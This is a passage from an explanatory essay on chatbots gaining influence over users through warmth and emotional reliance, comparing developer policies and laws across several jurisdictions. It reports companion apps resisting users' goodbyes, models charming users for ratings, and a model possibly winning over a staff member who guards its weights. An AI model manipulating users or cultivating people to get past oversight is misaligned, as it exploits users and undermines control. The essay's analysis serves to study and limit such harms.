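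The company gives no number for "substantially" and describes the threshold as exploratory, so an outsider can't tell whether a rapport effect of ten percentage points would cross it. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. The company could state the largest effect it would accept and then use a trial of the kind described earlier to show that a model stays below it.

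The threshold also covers only deliberate misuse by people. A model that learned in training to charm users for higher ratings would fall outside it, although the framework deals separately with models that might escape human control. The 2026 version added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe, though this tier does not apply to manipulation.

In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes about 14 pages to manipulation, including tests by outside evaluators, but its tests of safeguards against misuse cover only cyber-attacks and weapons such as biological ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also has a section on harmful manipulation.

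**OpenAI** has concentrated on emotional reliance, which it defines as attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. In an accompanying blog post, the company reported that 97% of the new model's replies to difficult test conversations about emotional reliance were acceptable, compared with 50% before. It also estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened attachment in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so that was roughly 1.2 million people.

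These are the most specific figures any large developer has given for the problem, but OpenAI did not say what score would stop a release. The test measures only how the model replies to someone who already seems dependent, so it can't show whether the model makes people dependent or whether dependent people comply with its requests.

More recent tests go beyond single replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (both 2026) include mental health tests in which simulated users try to draw out bad responses.

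OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a potentially catastrophic capability. Its original 2023 framework for such risks included it, but the company dropped persuasion in April 2025. The categories in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

The constitution Anthropic released for its model Claude in January 2026 tells Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in the user's real interest, judged by whether the person would endorse the reliance on reflection. Claude may give emotional support, but should also show that it cares about the user having other sources of support. The constitution rules out influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses a person's reason. It suggests that Claude check whether it would be comfortable telling the user how it is influencing them.

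| Developer | Published limit or test | Number attached |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for harmful manipulation | None |
| OpenAI | Test of replies to emotionally reliant users | 97% acceptable on difficult cases, but no stated pass mark |
| Anthropic | Rules against fostering dependence and manipulating users | None |

Anthropic's rules are the most relevant to the woman with the app because they apply to a single user and to small harms. A chatbot that told her "I'm asking because you like me and will find it hard to refuse" would lose most of its influence over her. But the rules work only if the model follows them, and they don't specify how often it may fail to. Google's threshold concerns harm on a much larger scale. OpenAI's test would probably not identify her, since she still has her job, her flat and her sister.

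### Limits in law

Lawmakers have mostly tried to keep users from mistaking chatbots for humans and to protect users who are suicidal or underage. The woman is an adult who knows she is talking to an AI and likes it, so her case is a useful test of what the laws cover.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements for adult users |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Applies since February 2025 | No manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm |
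| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Published July 2025, voluntary | Developers of the most advanced models assess the risk of harmful manipulation |
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and a procedure for users who mention suicide |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A notice where a reasonable person might think the chatbot is human, and a procedure on suicide |
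| China's interim measures on human-like AI services | In force since July 2026 | No emotional manipulation, no encouragement of dependence, and reminders during long sessions |

The EU's ban has the heaviest penalties, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Significant harm must also result or be reasonably likely.

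A harmless app does not meet the last condition. If the app emptied the woman's bank account, the harm would be clear, but a court would still have to decide whether six weeks of friendliness is a manipulative technique. The chatbot's claim that it looked forward to their talks might count as deceptive. A developer could reply that the woman knew it was a machine and that nobody had designed its warmth to sell anything.

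Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't listed, and it is doubtful that it would qualify as a social situation.

The Code of Practice helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, and it mentions influence over many turns of conversation. But it covers manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions. Asking one user to install an unwanted app is outside its scope, but making the same request to ten million users might be within it, as might trying to win over an employee who guards a model's weights. Signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

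The American laws would do little for the woman. California requires a notice only where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and it requires reminders every three hours to take a break only for users the company knows are minors. An early version of the bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps gamblers playing, but legislators removed that part. New York requires a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, which the woman already knows. The reminder must appear at the start of a conversation, though it need not appear there more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that.

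Reminding users that they are talking to an AI may still have some effect, since the students tested by Kleinert and colleagues felt less close to a partner they believed was an AI. But people can become attached to a model they know is an AI, as participants did in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. Thongbue Wongbandue, who thought "Big sis Billie" was a real woman, needed a reminder far more than they did, but the notice in his chat didn't stop him from setting out to meet her.

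**China's measures** come closest to her case. They prohibit providers from using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions, and from encouraging emotional dependence. Both rules apply whether or not the user thinks the chatbot is human. The provider must also let users leave easily, which seems to cover the attempts to keep users from saying goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps. The rules will be hard to apply, because someone has to decide whether installing an unneeded app is unreasonable, and whether a chatbot that people enjoy is encouraging dependence or is just good company. Regulators with wide discretion could also use these vague terms against products they dislike for other reasons.

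### What tight limits would cost

Making chatbots colder would be the simplest way to prevent influence through rapport, but some people benefit from warmth. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. A warm manner may also lead people to mention problems they would hide from a blunter chatbot, including thoughts of suicide, which would give the chatbot a chance to direct them to help.

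These benefits may not last. Kirk's team found no improvement in mental health or social life after people used a relationship-seeking AI for a month. But many adults enjoy things that don't improve their health, and most people would object if a company withheld those things from them for their own good.

A rule that made an effusive chatbot more restrained might make its users more attached, because attachment in Kirk's trial peaked at moderate warmth. The coldest version also left some users feeling more negative about the AI.

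Sudden changes to a model hurt people who are already attached to it, and some users of Replika and ChatGPT reacted to such changes as if they had lost a companion. A developer that has to make a popular model less affectionate can reduce the harm by giving users notice and making the change gradually. That isn't possible when a model is dangerous and the developer has to withdraw it immediately, which is a good reason not to let strong attachments form.

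Detection has similar drawbacks. A chatbot that turns formal whenever a classifier flags possible dependence will sometimes do so just after a user has confided something painful. With the error rates in the invented example, it would turn formal with more than 50 users who didn't need protection for every one it protected.

A more promising approach would limit what a chatbot may do with a user's affection. Hiniker and colleagues recommend banning designs that maximise engagement, and allowing designs that build attachment only where the attachment serves a specific user goal that the designer has to spell out. A company could also forbid its chatbots to ask users for money, access or favours on anyone else's behalf, and keep paid recommendations out of personal conversations. The woman's chatbot could then be as affectionate as she liked but could not ask her to install the app.

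Such a rule would miss slower kinds of influence, like a steady drift in the user's opinions, and it would not bind a fraudster who runs a model on their own computer. It would also do little to stop an employee who decides unprompted to help a model they are fond of, as Lemoine did. Organisations can protect themselves against that as banks do, by requiring a second person to approve anything important, and that person should not have spent the past year working with the same assistant.
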